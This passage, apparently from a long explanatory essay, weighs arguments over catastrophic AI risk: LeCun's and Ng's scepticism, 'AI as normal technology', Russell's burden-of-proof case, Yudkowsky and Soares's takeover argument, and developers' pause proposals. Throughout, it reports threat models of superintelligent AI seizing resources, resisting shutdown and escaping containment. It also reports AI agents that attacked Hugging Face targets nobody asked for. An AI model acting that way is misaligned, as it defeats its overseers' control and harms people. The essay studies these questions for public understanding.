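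Both men gave examples of refinement from AI itself. Ng pointed out that early language models produced a lot of toxic text, and that developers greatly reduced it by training later models to follow instructions, although the models still made things up. LeCun told TIME in 2023 that Facebook's software had gone from detecting about 25 per cent of hate speech to taking down 95 per cent automatically in about five years. Meta calculates such rates from the posts it acts on, leaving out posts that nobody caught, so the second figure is less impressive than it sounds. Still, the software improved a lot through the method LeCun recommends.

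### Why he expects no sudden leap

LeCun says that the arrival of superintelligence is "not going to be an event". He expects researchers to build something like a cat or a parrot, learn how to control it, and then work their way up. He expects many groups to do this at once and to copy each other's breakthroughs quickly, because researchers change jobs and because people are willing to invest in something once they know it is possible. His example is AlphaGo, the Go-playing program from Google's DeepMind, which he says others reproduced within three months.

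LeCun also doubts that anybody could make such a breakthrough alone. In his conversation with Manyika, he dismissed the idea that ten people working in secret could build human-level AI within a few years. He thinks the problem is so hard that it will take the whole scientific community, and the two discuss this as an argument for open research.

If nobody gets far ahead, a dangerous system will face others that are about as capable. LeCun told Fridman that "my smart AI police" would deal with "your rogue AI". If a hostile government built an AI to talk Americans into voting its way, that AI would have to get past each voter's own AI assistant, which would be at least as clever and would treat the message as spam.

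In January 2024 a TIME interviewer objected to LeCun that real police have a monopoly on force, which they would lose if anybody could download a powerful AI. LeCun replied that Americans can buy guns anywhere. Asked whether that was going well, he said guns were a much bigger danger to North Americans than AI.

### Why he expects no rebellion and no reckless launch

LeCun thinks that people who fear an AI takeover are attributing human nature to machines. He argued this with the neuroscientist Tony Zador in *Scientific American* in 2019, and has repeated it since. He says that humans, baboons and wolves want to dominate because they evolved in hierarchical groups, while orangutans, which are nearly as clever as we are but mostly live alone, have no such desire. Even among people, he says, the cleverest are seldom the ones who want to be in charge. Engineers will choose an AI's goals, and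 he sees no reason for them to include a drive to dominate, since nobody would buy the result. His critics reply that a machine could seek power as a means to some other goal, without wanting power for its own sake.

The premise about deployment depends on incentives as well as good sense. A company that sells a dangerous product can lose customers, face lawsuits and attract regulators. Asianet Newsable's *Google Brain Co-founder Calls AI Extinction Warnings ‘More Science Fiction Than Science’* reports Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, as saying that competition and liability already give laboratories enough reason to build systems safely. Jensen Huang of Nvidia said that companies could move quickly and still pause when a system was not safe. LeCun also accepts regulation of AI products, as he does for drugs, cars and aircraft.

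If a bad design did get out, people could turn it off. LeCun told his Paris audience in 2023 that AI would still run in a data centre "with an off switch", according to Taylor. A government can order a company to shut down its servers, but Ng argued that not even the most powerful government can switch off a pathogen. In 1975, biologists meeting at Asilomar in California agreed on containment rules for experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Ng thought they were right, because an experiment could have released a new disease.

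Ng therefore does not object in principle to precautions against a disaster that has not happened yet. But he wants a plausible account of how it could happen and a reason to think nobody could stop it partway, and he thought there was neither for AI.

### Why he thinks alarm is premature

LeCun asked Ng how anybody could design seat belts before cars existed, or safe jet engines before aeroplanes did. Engineers who want to prevent failures need to know which parts can fail, and nobody can yet list the parts of a human-level AI. On this view, people who worry about an AI takeover are worrying about an imagined machine, and they cannot test whether a precaution would work on it.

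LLMs obviously exist, so LeCun also has to show that they are not an early form of this machine. He gave TIME some arithmetic in January 2024. Developers trained an LLM on about 10 trillion tokens, the fragments into which they cut text. At two bytes per token, that is 2 × 10¹³ bytes, and a person would need 170,000 years to read it. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun estimated that the optic nerve carries 20 megabytes per second. Then:

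16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 20 million bytes ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁵ bytes

The child has therefore taken in more than 50 times as much data as the LLM, nearly all of it about how the physical world behaves. The interviewer objected that text contains the history of human knowledge, whereas a child's eyes provide only basic facts about space and objects. LeCun replied that most human knowledge consists of such basic facts, which nobody writes down.

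The calculation is good evidence that LLMs lack something children have, but weaker evidence that they will never be dangerous, because a system could be very bad at clearing a table and still be very good at breaking into computers. LeCun also admits that the success of LLMs surprised him.

LeCun has not softened his position since. Speaking at Brown University in April 2026, he said that an industry with hundreds of billions of dollars invested was counting on LLMs to reach human-level intelligence, and called this "complete BS" (Brown University, 2026). At a conference in Paris in July, he again argued that a child learns more from watching the world than a chatbot does from all the text online (Dina, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, 2026). In September, four days after Amodei called for a slowdown, LeCun told students at Sciences Po in Paris that LLMs were not a viable path to intelligence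 like ours. *Pour Yann Le Cun, “les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine”* (Alliancy, 2026) observed that he and Amodei now disagree about the technology itself, before they get to the risk.

This argument for waiting will eventually stop applying, and LeCun's own forecasts suggest that this may happen soon. In 2023 he expected machines to match people in every domain within the next few decades. In a later talk he thought human-level AI possible in five to ten years with new designs, according to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*. If the later forecast is right, he will soon have to drop the claim that it is too early and argue only that the engineering will go well.

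### What he thinks alarm costs

LeCun compared the pause proposed in 2023 to the Ottoman Empire's resistance to the printing press, which he blamed for the empire's decline from a leading centre of mathematics and science to an intellectual backwater. Ng added that a pause would delay useful work in education and health care.

LeCun told Fridman that concentrated power was a much bigger danger than any other. If fear led governments to keep AI "under lock and key", he said, a few companies would control what everybody reads and hears. He also suspects some of those companies of encouraging the fear to get rules that suit them.

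In May 2026 LeCun told the news site Axios that some high-school students were depressed because they had read that AI would take their future jobs and then wipe out humanity. Angelo (2026), in *An AI ‘godfather’ says CEOs hyping job loss are ‘extremely destructive’*, and TVN24, in *Nie zniszczy świata ani rynku pracy*, reported the interview. According to TVN24, he meant a small share of students. *Yann LeCun contro il CEO di Anthropic Dario Amodei* (De Agostini, 2026) reports that in October he told Fortune that saying AI could kill us all was "incredibly destructive" to a public already scared to death.

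These harms may well be real, although LeCun gives no figures for them. But they aren't evidence that the alarm is mistaken, just as a patient's fear isn't evidence that a cancer diagnosis is wrong. If AI might kill everybody, making some teenagers unhappy and delaying useful products would matter much less than preventing that, so this premise should persuade only people who already think the danger is remote.

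### AI as normal technology

LeCun's argument that alarm is premature fails if LLMs turn out to be the turbojet in his analogy. The argument of the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor does not have this weakness. Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), compares AI to electricity and the internet. They use "normal" to mean that people will adopt AI gradually and can stay in control of it, not that its effects will be minor, since electricity and the internet both changed the world. They criticize utopians and pessimists alike for treating AI as "akin to a separate species" (quoted in Berkman Klein Center, 2025).

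Narayanan and Kapoor divide technical change into three processes that run at different speeds. Invention produces new methods, such as LLMs. Innovation turns the methods into products, such as an editor that helps programmers write code. Diffusion is the spread of the products as people try them and then rearrange their work around them. Laboratories can invent very quickly without speeding up innovation or diffusion. In *AI as Normal Technology*, his slides on their paper, Narayanan stresses the large gap between models and products, and warns that testing a model does not show whether a product built on it is useful.

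The economist Paul David found that factories took about forty years from the first power stations to gain much from electricity. At first, owners replaced the steam engine with one big electric motor and gained little. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor, laid out the factory around the flow of work, and retrained everybody.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect safety concerns to slow AI adoption further. One of their examples is a program that American hospitals used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its developer reported good results, but outside researchers who checked it at one hospital system found that it missed two-thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. Experiences like this make hospitals careful. According to a published summary, *AI as Normal Technology* claims that wherever mistakes have serious consequences, adoption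 trails capability by decades because institutions and regulators limit its speed. In a May 2025 follow-up, *AGI is not a milestone*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no level of capability will have sudden effects when a model reaches it.

Slow adoption gives people time, and the essay recommends using it to apply familiar methods of control. Engineers can give a system only the permissions it needs, monitor what it does, and install devices that cut it off when it misbehaves, as a circuit breaker cuts off current when there is an electrical fault. None of this requires the system to have good intentions. The two researchers care less about how intelligent a system is than about how much power people give it.

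Narayanan and Kapoor apply this to a well-known thought experiment in which a superintelligent AI, told to make as many paperclips as possible, turns the whole world into paperclips. They answer that nobody would give such a system control of anything important until it had done well at smaller jobs, and that a machine so stupidly literal would have failed at those. They regard a system that deceives its testers as an engineering problem too, although an important one.

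Misuse calls for defences outside the model. A model asked to write a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish an advertisement for shoes from an attempt to steal passwords. The essay therefore favours email filters and browsers, which can check where the message came from and where its links lead, over teaching the model to refuse.

For catastrophic risks, *AI as Normal Technology* recommends resilience, which means making society better able to withstand and recover from harm. It argues against using licences and bans to keep powerful AI in a few hands, because such limits are hard to enforce once many people know how to build these systems, and because they create a few points of failure on which everybody depends. Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to pay for research and reporting that would reduce uncertainty about AI's risks. A review in Jotwell, a journal in which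 law professors recommend recent scholarship, adds that their argument does not extend to laws against harms AI already causes, such as deepfakes.

### Where the two versions part

LeCun has no doubt that machines will one day surpass people in every field, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized". LeCun is calm because he thinks LLMs are the wrong design. Narayanan and Kapoor would be nearly as calm if LLMs were the right design and kept improving, because they think the slow part is putting a model to use after its invention. LeCun uses "gradual" to describe the machines' capabilities, not their effects as Narayanan and Kapoor do.

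LeCun wants engineers to build guardrails into the machine, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor rely mostly on safeguards outside it, including permissions, monitoring, laws and buyers' caution. Their approach is closer to treating safety as a property of the whole system in use.

Different evidence would therefore change the minds of LeCun and of Narayanan and Kapoor. If somebody built a machine that learned as a cat does, LeCun could no longer say that there was no design to work on, but Narayanan and Kapoor would still expect many years to pass before it mattered much. If armies and power companies started giving new models wide authority within weeks of their release, that would seriously weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's case, but LeCun could still say that nobody had invented human-level AI.

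### Jordan and Ng

Michael I. Jordan, an emeritus professor at Berkeley who now works in Paris, is one of the most influential researchers in machine learning. In 2019 he warned that the term "artificial intelligence" would mislead people. Cerf (2026) found him exasperated in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, an interview published in the French newspaper Libération on 4 October. Jordan called superintelligence a science-fiction term that people were welcome to discuss so long as it did not dominate public debate.

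Jordan rejects the reasoning he attributes to Hinton: we have worked out how the brain learns, we can reproduce it in silicon, we can make as many copies as we like, and the copies can pool what they learn until they far exceed us. He said none of these steps was credible, but did not explain in the interview what was wrong with each. Copying a model and sharing what it has learned is routine for software, so he presumably objects mainly to the first two steps and the conclusion.

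Jordan blamed the attack on Hugging Face mainly on bad engineering, and said that chemical engineers would never have allowed explosions just to see how bad they could get. Chemical plants have still blown up, and engineers learned a good deal from the 1974 explosion at Flixborough in England, which killed 28 people. But Jordan's complaint is about discipline. He thinks older fields already know how to run dangerous experiments and that AI laboratories have not bothered to learn. His idea of ordinary engineering is more demanding than LeCun's trial and correction, because it requires care before the first accident. He nevertheless dismissed the laboratories' calls for a slowdown as theatre.

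In a famous joke from 2015, Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, said he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars. People might have that problem one day, but they had not yet set foot on the planet. In 2023 he still thought an AI outwitting billions of people was implausible for decades, and perhaps centuries.

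In September 2026 he told Bloomberg TV that warnings of extinction were "much more science fiction than science", and that the industry should work on practical problems such as cybersecurity and better testing. In a speech in New Delhi that October, reported in NDTV Profit's *'A Ridiculous Statement For Any Business To Make'* (2026), he compared AI with aviation. He said that we can't control aircraft perfectly but do it pretty well because engineers kept finding and fixing problems, and that "we are now in the middle of that process with AI". He also wanted the law to hold people responsible for what their AI does, arguing that nobody blames the hammer for a dent in the wall.

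Ng's conclusion has hardly changed in eleven years, but his reason has. He used to compare the worry to overpopulation on Mars, where there was nothing to fix. Now he says that engineers are already fixing the problems and that there is important work to do on controlling AI agents. He therefore no longer needs the premise that the design is missing, and he cannot easily use it, because engineers can only refine something that exists. LeCun still holds that the engineering that will make superintelligence safe has not begun.

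### What the view predicts

Some of the view's forecasts are hard to check. LeCun's standard for human-level AI includes physical skills, so an LLM that did nearly every office job would not refute him. Jordan expects businesses to abandon OpenAI and Anthropic for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, but that would show only that he understood the market. A run of minor accidents will not decide much either, since many people who fear a catastrophe expect minor accidents first.

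The table lists forecasts that events in the next few years could count against. People who hold this view made most of them explicitly, but those in the rows on rival systems and accidents are inferred from their arguments.

| Forecast | Who is committed to it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| LLMs will not reach human-level AI, however large they become | LeCun | An LLM-based system that learns new physical tasks about as quickly as people do, such as driving in some 20 hours |
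| Rivals will soon match any breakthrough, and defensive AI will keep pace with hostile AI | LeCun | One developer staying far ahead for years, or attacks that equally advanced defences repeatedly fail to stop |
| Escapes by AI agents will become rarer and milder as laboratories improve their containment | LeCun, Ng | Escapes that grow more serious although competent engineers have closed the known gaps |
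| Hospitals, courts and other users with much to lose will adopt AI years or decades after it becomes capable | Narayanan and Kapoor | Such users widely giving new models authority over important decisions within a year or two |
| AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests | Narayanan and Kapoor | Repeated, well-run trials in which it does |
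| AI will not eliminate 20 per cent of jobs, and its full effects will take more than a decade to arrive | LeCun | Job losses on that scale within a few years, with no comparable growth in new work |

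## The case that safety must be shown before such systems are built

The only way to check most of these forecasts is to build more capable AI, which LeCun's critics think is reckless. Stuart Russell, Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark think developers should have to prove their systems are safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think nobody could prove this with present methods, and that a mistake would kill everyone. The leading developers want to keep building, test as they go, and slow down when a test gives them reason to.

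### Turning the aviation standard round

Russell, a professor at Berkeley who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, accepts the comparison with aircraft but draws the opposite conclusion from it. NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy* reports that, in response to Amodei's call for a slowdown in September 2026, he compared simply slowing down to heading for a cliff at 40 miles an hour instead of 60. He wanted a barrier that developers could pass only by demonstrating that their system had the necessary safety properties, and he thought Amodei was really asking for this too. "You don't get to sell an aeroplane and put passengers into it," he said, until it meets the safety requirements.

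Russell could accept LeCun's forecast that engineers will one day make AI as safe as jets and still oppose deploying it before then. He also shares LeCun's doubts about LLMs. In December 2025 he said they might have plateaued, and he put the chance of the AI investment bubble bursting at 75 per cent. He hoped this would give everybody a decade to move to safer designs.

In *Stuart Russell on Why AI Safety Needs a Voice Beyond Big Tech* (2026), Stellar Moments' unofficial summary of a webinar, Russell imagines that the aviation industry had bred giant birds to carry passengers instead of building machines. The FAA asks for a guarantee of safety. The breeders answer that they can't give one, because they don't know how the birds work, and the birds keep eating the passengers or dropping them in the ocean. Russell thinks LLM developers are in the same situation. If they can't give guarantees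 about a huge network that they don't understand, he says, they may have to build AI in some other way.

According to the same summary, an engine must run for 80,000 hours without failure to be certified, but the American endurance test lasts 150 hours. The correction strengthens Russell's argument, because regulators can accept such a short test only when engineers understand engines well. An AI developer would need about 300 million years without a disaster to show by testing alone that the risk is below one in 100 million a year, and it understands its systems much less well than engineers understand engines.

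The correction also shows that Russell's rule, read strictly, is more demanding than aviation's. The Comet passed its tests but had no service record, because no jet airliner had yet entered service. A regulator who insisted on proof of safety would have kept it, and perhaps its successors, on the ground.

Bengio has put the rule in a more flexible form. He, Hinton, Russell and 22 others argued in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Science, 2024) that developers of the most advanced AI should carry the burden of proof and meet it with safety cases. They pointed out that people can agree on this without agreeing on how capable AI will become, since a weak system is easy to defend as safe. The developer of such a system, such as LeCun's cat-level machine, could argue that it is safe simply because it can't do anything dangerous.

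In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) describe how developers could write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Companies in aviation and nuclear power already write them. The paper also discusses how much work remains before anybody could base important decisions on a safety case for AI. Once a model is able to do something dangerous, its developer can no longer argue that it is safe because it lacks the ability, and needs good evidence about how it will behave.

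### Where the risk limits come from

Russell wants a numerical limit for each kind of harm. He told Whitworth (2025), in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*, that if a one in ten million chance per year of a nuclear meltdown is acceptable, an acceptable chance of extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. Koch, a journalist who heard him speak, reports that Russell compares one in 100 million to the risk from an asteroid.

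He sets these limits against estimates from the heads of AI companies. Whitworth lists 25 per cent from Amodei, 20 from Elon Musk and 10 from Sundar Pichai of Google. Russell concluded that AI systems were 100,000 to a million times too dangerous. Two months later, in New Delhi, he said the industry was off by a factor of 10 to 50 million, according to Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026).

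The two answers differ about a hundredfold, probably because the executives' estimates don't come with a number of years. Take 10 per cent:

- If the whole risk falls in one year, it is 10 million times the limit of one in 100 million.
- If it is spread over a century, it is about 0.1 per cent a year. That is 100,000 times the limit of one in 100 million, and a million times the limit of one in a billion.

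Russell's factors are worth little as measurements because they start from a guess, but his conclusion doesn't depend on the guess being accurate. If 10 per cent over a century is a thousand times too high, the risk from AI is still 100 times the looser limit.

The nuclear baseline is also questionable. According to Koch, Russell uses one in a million a year, and the International Atomic Energy Agency's target for severe core damage in new reactors is looser still, at one in 100,000. The actual meltdown rate has been much higher than any of these. At least five power reactors have melted down (one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima) in about 20,000 reactor-years of operation, or roughly one every 4,000 reactor-years.

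In another respect, Russell is lenient. He told Gilman, in *Waiting for the AI Chernobyl*, that Chernobyl killed around 4,000 people. Extinction would kill about two million times as many, yet his limit on the risk of extinction is only 10 to 100 times stricter than his limit on the risk of a meltdown.

LeCun has put the chance of AI wiping out humanity below the chance of an asteroid doing it, so by his estimate AI already meets the safety standard. A burden of proof is meant to handle this kind of disagreement. LeCun would have to show that his estimate was right, and his confidence alone would not be enough, just as the FAA does not certify an aircraft because its designer is confident in it.

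Tegmark, who teaches at MIT and runs the non-profit Future of Life Institute, wants AI companies to calculate the probability that they will lose control of a superintelligence. He calls this probability the Compton constant, after Arthur Compton, a leader of the atomic bomb project, which Tegmark takes as his precedent. During the Second World War, some physicists feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Compton later told the novelist Pearl Buck that he would have stopped if the odds had been worse than about three in a million. Tegmark's own estimate of the Compton constant is over 90 per cent, based on games in which weaker AI models supervised stronger ones.

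Hans Bethe, who led the theorists at Los Alamos, denied that anybody had ever calculated such odds. He said the physics ruled ignition out. If he was right, the bomb is a better precedent than Tegmark suggests, because the scientists showed before the first test that one catastrophe could not happen. They could do this because they had a good theory of nuclear reactions. Nobody has a comparable theory of what a trained network will do, so for now a Compton constant for AI would be a guess.

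### No second attempt

Russell also told Whitworth that building a superintelligence was like putting everyone in the world on a plane that never lands. The plane would have to work perfectly for ever, and nobody would have flown one before. Yudkowsky and Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, centre their argument on this problem in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They conclude that if anybody builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods and understanding, everybody on Earth will die.

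Yudkowsky and Soares say that AI systems are grown rather than crafted. Engineers write the program that trains a model, but the training adjusts billions of numbers, and nobody can tell from those numbers what the model will do.

Yudkowsky and Soares also expect training to produce systems that pursue goals. A model that must finish long, difficult tasks does better if it keeps going and finds ways around obstacles. They call this wanting something, in the sense that a chess program wants to protect its queen, whether or not it feels anything.

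They then argue that the systems' goals will differ from those their trainers intended. Natural selection shaped our ancestors to pass on their genes, and gave them a taste for sugar because sweet food supplied energy. Their descendants invented artificial sweeteners and contraception. Someone who knew only what natural selection rewarded could hardly have predicted either invention.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence with almost any strange goal would have reason to take resources that people need, and to stop people from switching it off or building a rival. So LeCun's claim that machines will have no wish to dominate does not reassure them.

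Yudkowsky and Soares also think humanity would lose the conflict. They don't claim to know how, just as an amateur playing a strong chess program can't say which moves will beat him but can be fairly sure he will lose. Russell makes the same point with chimpanzees, which can't understand how humans could make them extinct because they have no concept of nuclear weapons.

The last premise distinguishes AI from jets. Yudkowsky and Soares divide history into the time before an AI is able to kill everybody and the time after. In the time before, engineers can test their methods only on systems that lack this ability. They find out whether the methods work on a system that has it only when they build one, and if the methods fail, nobody is left to improve them. After the Comet crashes, de Havilland still had engineers who could improve the jet, and Britain still had a water tank for testing it.

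Yudkowsky and Soares use three older kinds of engineering to explain why they expect the first attempt at superintelligence to fail. One is the space probe, which is out of reach after launch, so its builders must find their mistakes on the ground, and they often don't. In 1999 NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter because one team's software used pounds of force where another's expected newtons. The comparison is inexact because NASA's engineers survived to learn from the loss and fly better probes. Yudkowsky and Soares's central claim is that a failure with superintelligence would kill the engineers too.

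Their second case is the nuclear reactor. Each fission releases neutrons that can cause further fissions, and if each generation of neutrons is slightly larger than the last, the power grows. Operators can control this because a small fraction of the neutrons, less than one per cent, are released seconds or more later. If the reaction can grow without these delayed neutrons, the power can multiply many times in under a second, too fast for a human to react. At Chernobyl in 1986 the operators pressed the shutdown button, but the control rods had graphite tips that briefly increased the reaction as they went in. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI to have a similarly narrow margin, especially if AI systems start to improve their own successors.

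The third is computer security. Aircraft engineers can assume that two rare, independent faults will almost never occur together by chance, but an attacker looks for that combination and produces it on purpose. A superintelligence that wanted to escape its restraints would also look for their weaknesses, so its makers would underestimate the risk if they multiplied small probabilities.

The best objections are to the premise about goals. In his review of the book, the philosopher William MacAskill replied that AI developers are trying to make systems that behave well in new situations, whereas evolution had no aim of producing creatures that would still spread their genes in a world of supermarkets. Developers can also inspect a model, change its training and try again. This makes shaping a model's goals easier than the comparison with evolution suggests, but it does not refute the last premise,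 because all of that correction happens while the models are still too weak to take over. Yudkowsky and Soares disagree with more hopeful researchers mainly about whether lessons learned from weak models carry over to strong ones.

Russell thinks a superintelligence can be made safe, but only by a "long, narrow, difficult technology path" that the industry isn't following. He would therefore let a developer build one if it had a good enough proof of safety. Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody is close to having such a proof. They want governments to put all large collections of AI chips under international inspection, where "large" means more than eight of the best chips of 2024.

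### The developers' middle course

The leading developers agree that AI could be catastrophic but are still building it. According to Russell (Fortune, 2026), each company's head wants to "disarm", but investors would replace anyone who did so alone, and competitors would take the company's place. One of these executives told Russell that governments would act only after a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, and that this was the best outcome they could hope for.

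For several years the companies responded by making their own rules. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It set thresholds of dangerous capability, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and specified the safeguards Anthropic must have in place when a model reached each one. If the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would pause. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted their own versions. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed extending the idea to the whole industry. If one developer's model failed a test for dangerous capabilities, that developer and its rivals would all pause related work until they had adequate precautions.

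The companies have since weakened these promises. In April 2025 OpenAI allowed itself to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change publicly and to check first that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Semafor reported that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

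If every developer adopts such an exception and makes its caution depend on its rivals, the least careful developer sets the standard for all of them. A company would understandably want the exception, because if careful developers stop and a careless one doesn't, the careless one will build the most capable system.

In June 2026, Amodei called in *Policy on the AI Exponential* for laws and a regulator modelled on the FAA. Outside experts would test the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release. He added that the most powerful systems might soon resemble nuclear material more than aircraft, and that governments might then need harsher measures.

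Amodei didn't want to write those harsher measures yet because, he says, Anthropic had learned from its own policy how badly people predict which rules will matter. If a company fixes a list of safety requirements for future models, he writes, it may spend 95 per cent of its effort on requirements that turn out to matter very little, and miss some of the biggest dangers because nobody listed them. This is good evidence for LeCun's claim that detailed rules can come too early, but it doesn't help with a danger that leaves no time to revise the list.

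Three months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for the whole industry to slow down. He had changed his mind because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, which could leave safety research behind, and because the agents that attacked Hugging Face had worked together against targets nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers, and perhaps do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

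His plan has three steps, and training would continue throughout. First, developers would give outside evaluators the same access employees have, as some banks do with government supervisors. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits on the speed of progress, with governments' help where competition law is an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

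Amodei still thinks that the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense. He writes that studying the dangers of AI with the models of that time would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He and LeCun so agree that safety work needs a suitable system to study. LeCun thinks no such system exists yet, while Amodei thinks one arrived in the last three years and that studying it for an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

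*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) sets out principles for a law, which Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes. Companies would assess the risks when they start training a model or using it internally, and regulators could stop the training or the use. Companies could not use a much more capable model to help build its successors for the first 60 to 90 days, except in safety work. Regulators would also block models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, but Amodei proposed no values for these thresholds.

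Anthropic took some of these steps without waiting for a law. It delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reports that six researchers from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, have had employee-like access since mid-October. Anthropic set a 14-day waiting period for its own models, much shorter than the one it wants the law to impose on everyone.

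Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes several critics of the proposal who want stronger rules. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety organisation, said that nothing in the proposal would stop progress from speeding up dramatically. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, said that the only federal bill Anthropic had supported did none of what the essay describes. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project raised a more fundamental objection, that nobody knows how to determine reliably what a model might do later, so judging models one at a time could give dangerous ones a "stamp of approval".

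Amodei also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei explains neither why he believes it can be done safely nor how he would find out if he were wrong. Boeing was similarly confident in MCAS until two planes had crashed.

It is also unclear whether Amodei would welcome a halt that everybody joined. Gilman reports that Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind both said in 2026 that they would stop if everybody else did. But in November Amodei called pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". One of his reasons is that authoritarian states must not develop powerful AI first, which a universal halt would prevent. Another is the good that AI could do, which even a universal halt would delay.

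### The demand for a ban

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that the work will be done "safely and controllably" and strong public support. The AI Safety Newsletter counted more than 50,000 signatures, including those of five Nobel laureates. Russell, Bengio and Hinton signed, while Amodei and Sam Altman of OpenAI did not. One signatory stressed in Asia Times that, unlike the open letter of 2023, the statement does not ask for a temporary pause.

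The second condition is easier to check than the first. *Statement on Superintelligence*, an online forum discussion begun by plex (2025), quotes a poll published with the Statement in which 64 per cent felt that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proved safe, and only 5 per cent supported fast, unregulated development. The institute was campaigning for the ban, so its poll warrants some caution, but the margin is wide.

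Scientific consensus is harder to establish, because the Statement names no authority or test for it, whereas the FAA certifies aircraft against published requirements. The winners of the 2018 Turing Award disagree about whether superintelligence is dangerous at all, so a ban that waits for broad agreement might last for decades, which many of the signatories would welcome.

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar took up this demand by introducing a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence in the United States and pause advanced AI development until federal rules were in place.

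In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026), Andrea Miotti, who runs the non-profit ControlAI, calls for countries to agree to a ban. He argues that no technical method in sight would keep people in control of AI vastly more capable than they are, and that even a company that found one could not stop a rival from going ahead without it. He also says that no government has an interest in a machine that could overpower its own army.

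He thinks inspectors could enforce the ban because so few companies make what advanced AI needs. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all the best AI chips, using machines that only ASML in the Netherlands can build, and Nvidia produces most of the leading designs. The data centres use as much power as small cities, and satellites can see them. Member countries would verify one another's compliance and use sanctions, export controls and intelligence work against anybody who tried to build a superintelligence.

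Miotti's precedent is nuclear weapons, which nobody has used in war since 1945. But nine countries now have them, and the world has survived this because a country can own a bomb without detonating it. By Miotti's account, one superintelligence in one country could be enough to kill everybody, so his treaty would have to work much better than the nuclear ones have.

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama shared the article, and LeCun answered that banning superintelligence was like banning turbojets in 1920. This doesn't answer the fear of extinction, because it assumes that superintelligence would turn out as well as turbojets did, which is what he needs to show. The comparison works better as an objection to the treaty's wording. Miotti defines superintelligence by what it could do, such as overpowering a country's defences, and inspectors could confirm that only after somebody had built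 it. Inspectors would therefore have to limit something they can count, such as chips, which would also stop some harmless research.

The limit would also not last forever. Miotti admits that better algorithms and smaller, more efficient chips could make monitoring impossible within a few years, so he wants governments to act now. For this reason, Yudkowsky and Soares would also outlaw publishing research that makes AI more efficient. That would end the open research that LeCun relies on to make AI safe.

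## Will failures stay small enough to learn from?

LeCun expects engineers to make AI safe by studying its failures. This works only if someone is still able to study each failure afterward. Suppose AI will fail n times before engineers make it safe, and each failure independently has a probability p of being irrecoverable. Humanity then gets through all n failures with probability (1 − p)^n.

| Chance that one failure is irrecoverable | Chance of surviving 10 failures | 100 failures | 1,000 failures |
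|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Jet airliners have had several hundred fatal accidents, but no crash could have killed everybody who knew how to build a better aircraft. The probability p that a failure would leave nobody able to learn from it was therefore zero. For AI, even a small p would matter a great deal, and nobody has measured it.

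Counting past failures doesn't help much in estimating p, the chance that a failure is irrecoverable. As with engine tests, if a hundred failures have all been recoverable, we can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that p is below about 3 per cent. If p were 3 per cent, humanity would have about a 5 per cent chance of surviving the next hundred failures. We would also probably have counted no irrecoverable failures whatever p was, because such a failure might have left nobody to count it.

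The probability p is also unlikely to stay the same. Suppose it starts at one in a million and grows by 10 per cent with each failure, because AI keeps getting more capable. The first 50 failures then carry a total risk of about 0.1 per cent, and the next 50 about 13 per cent. An engineer looking back after the fiftieth would see an excellent record. But corrections can also lower p. If it starts at one in 1,000 and each correction cuts it by 5 per cent, the total risk never exceeds about 2 per cent, however many failures occur.

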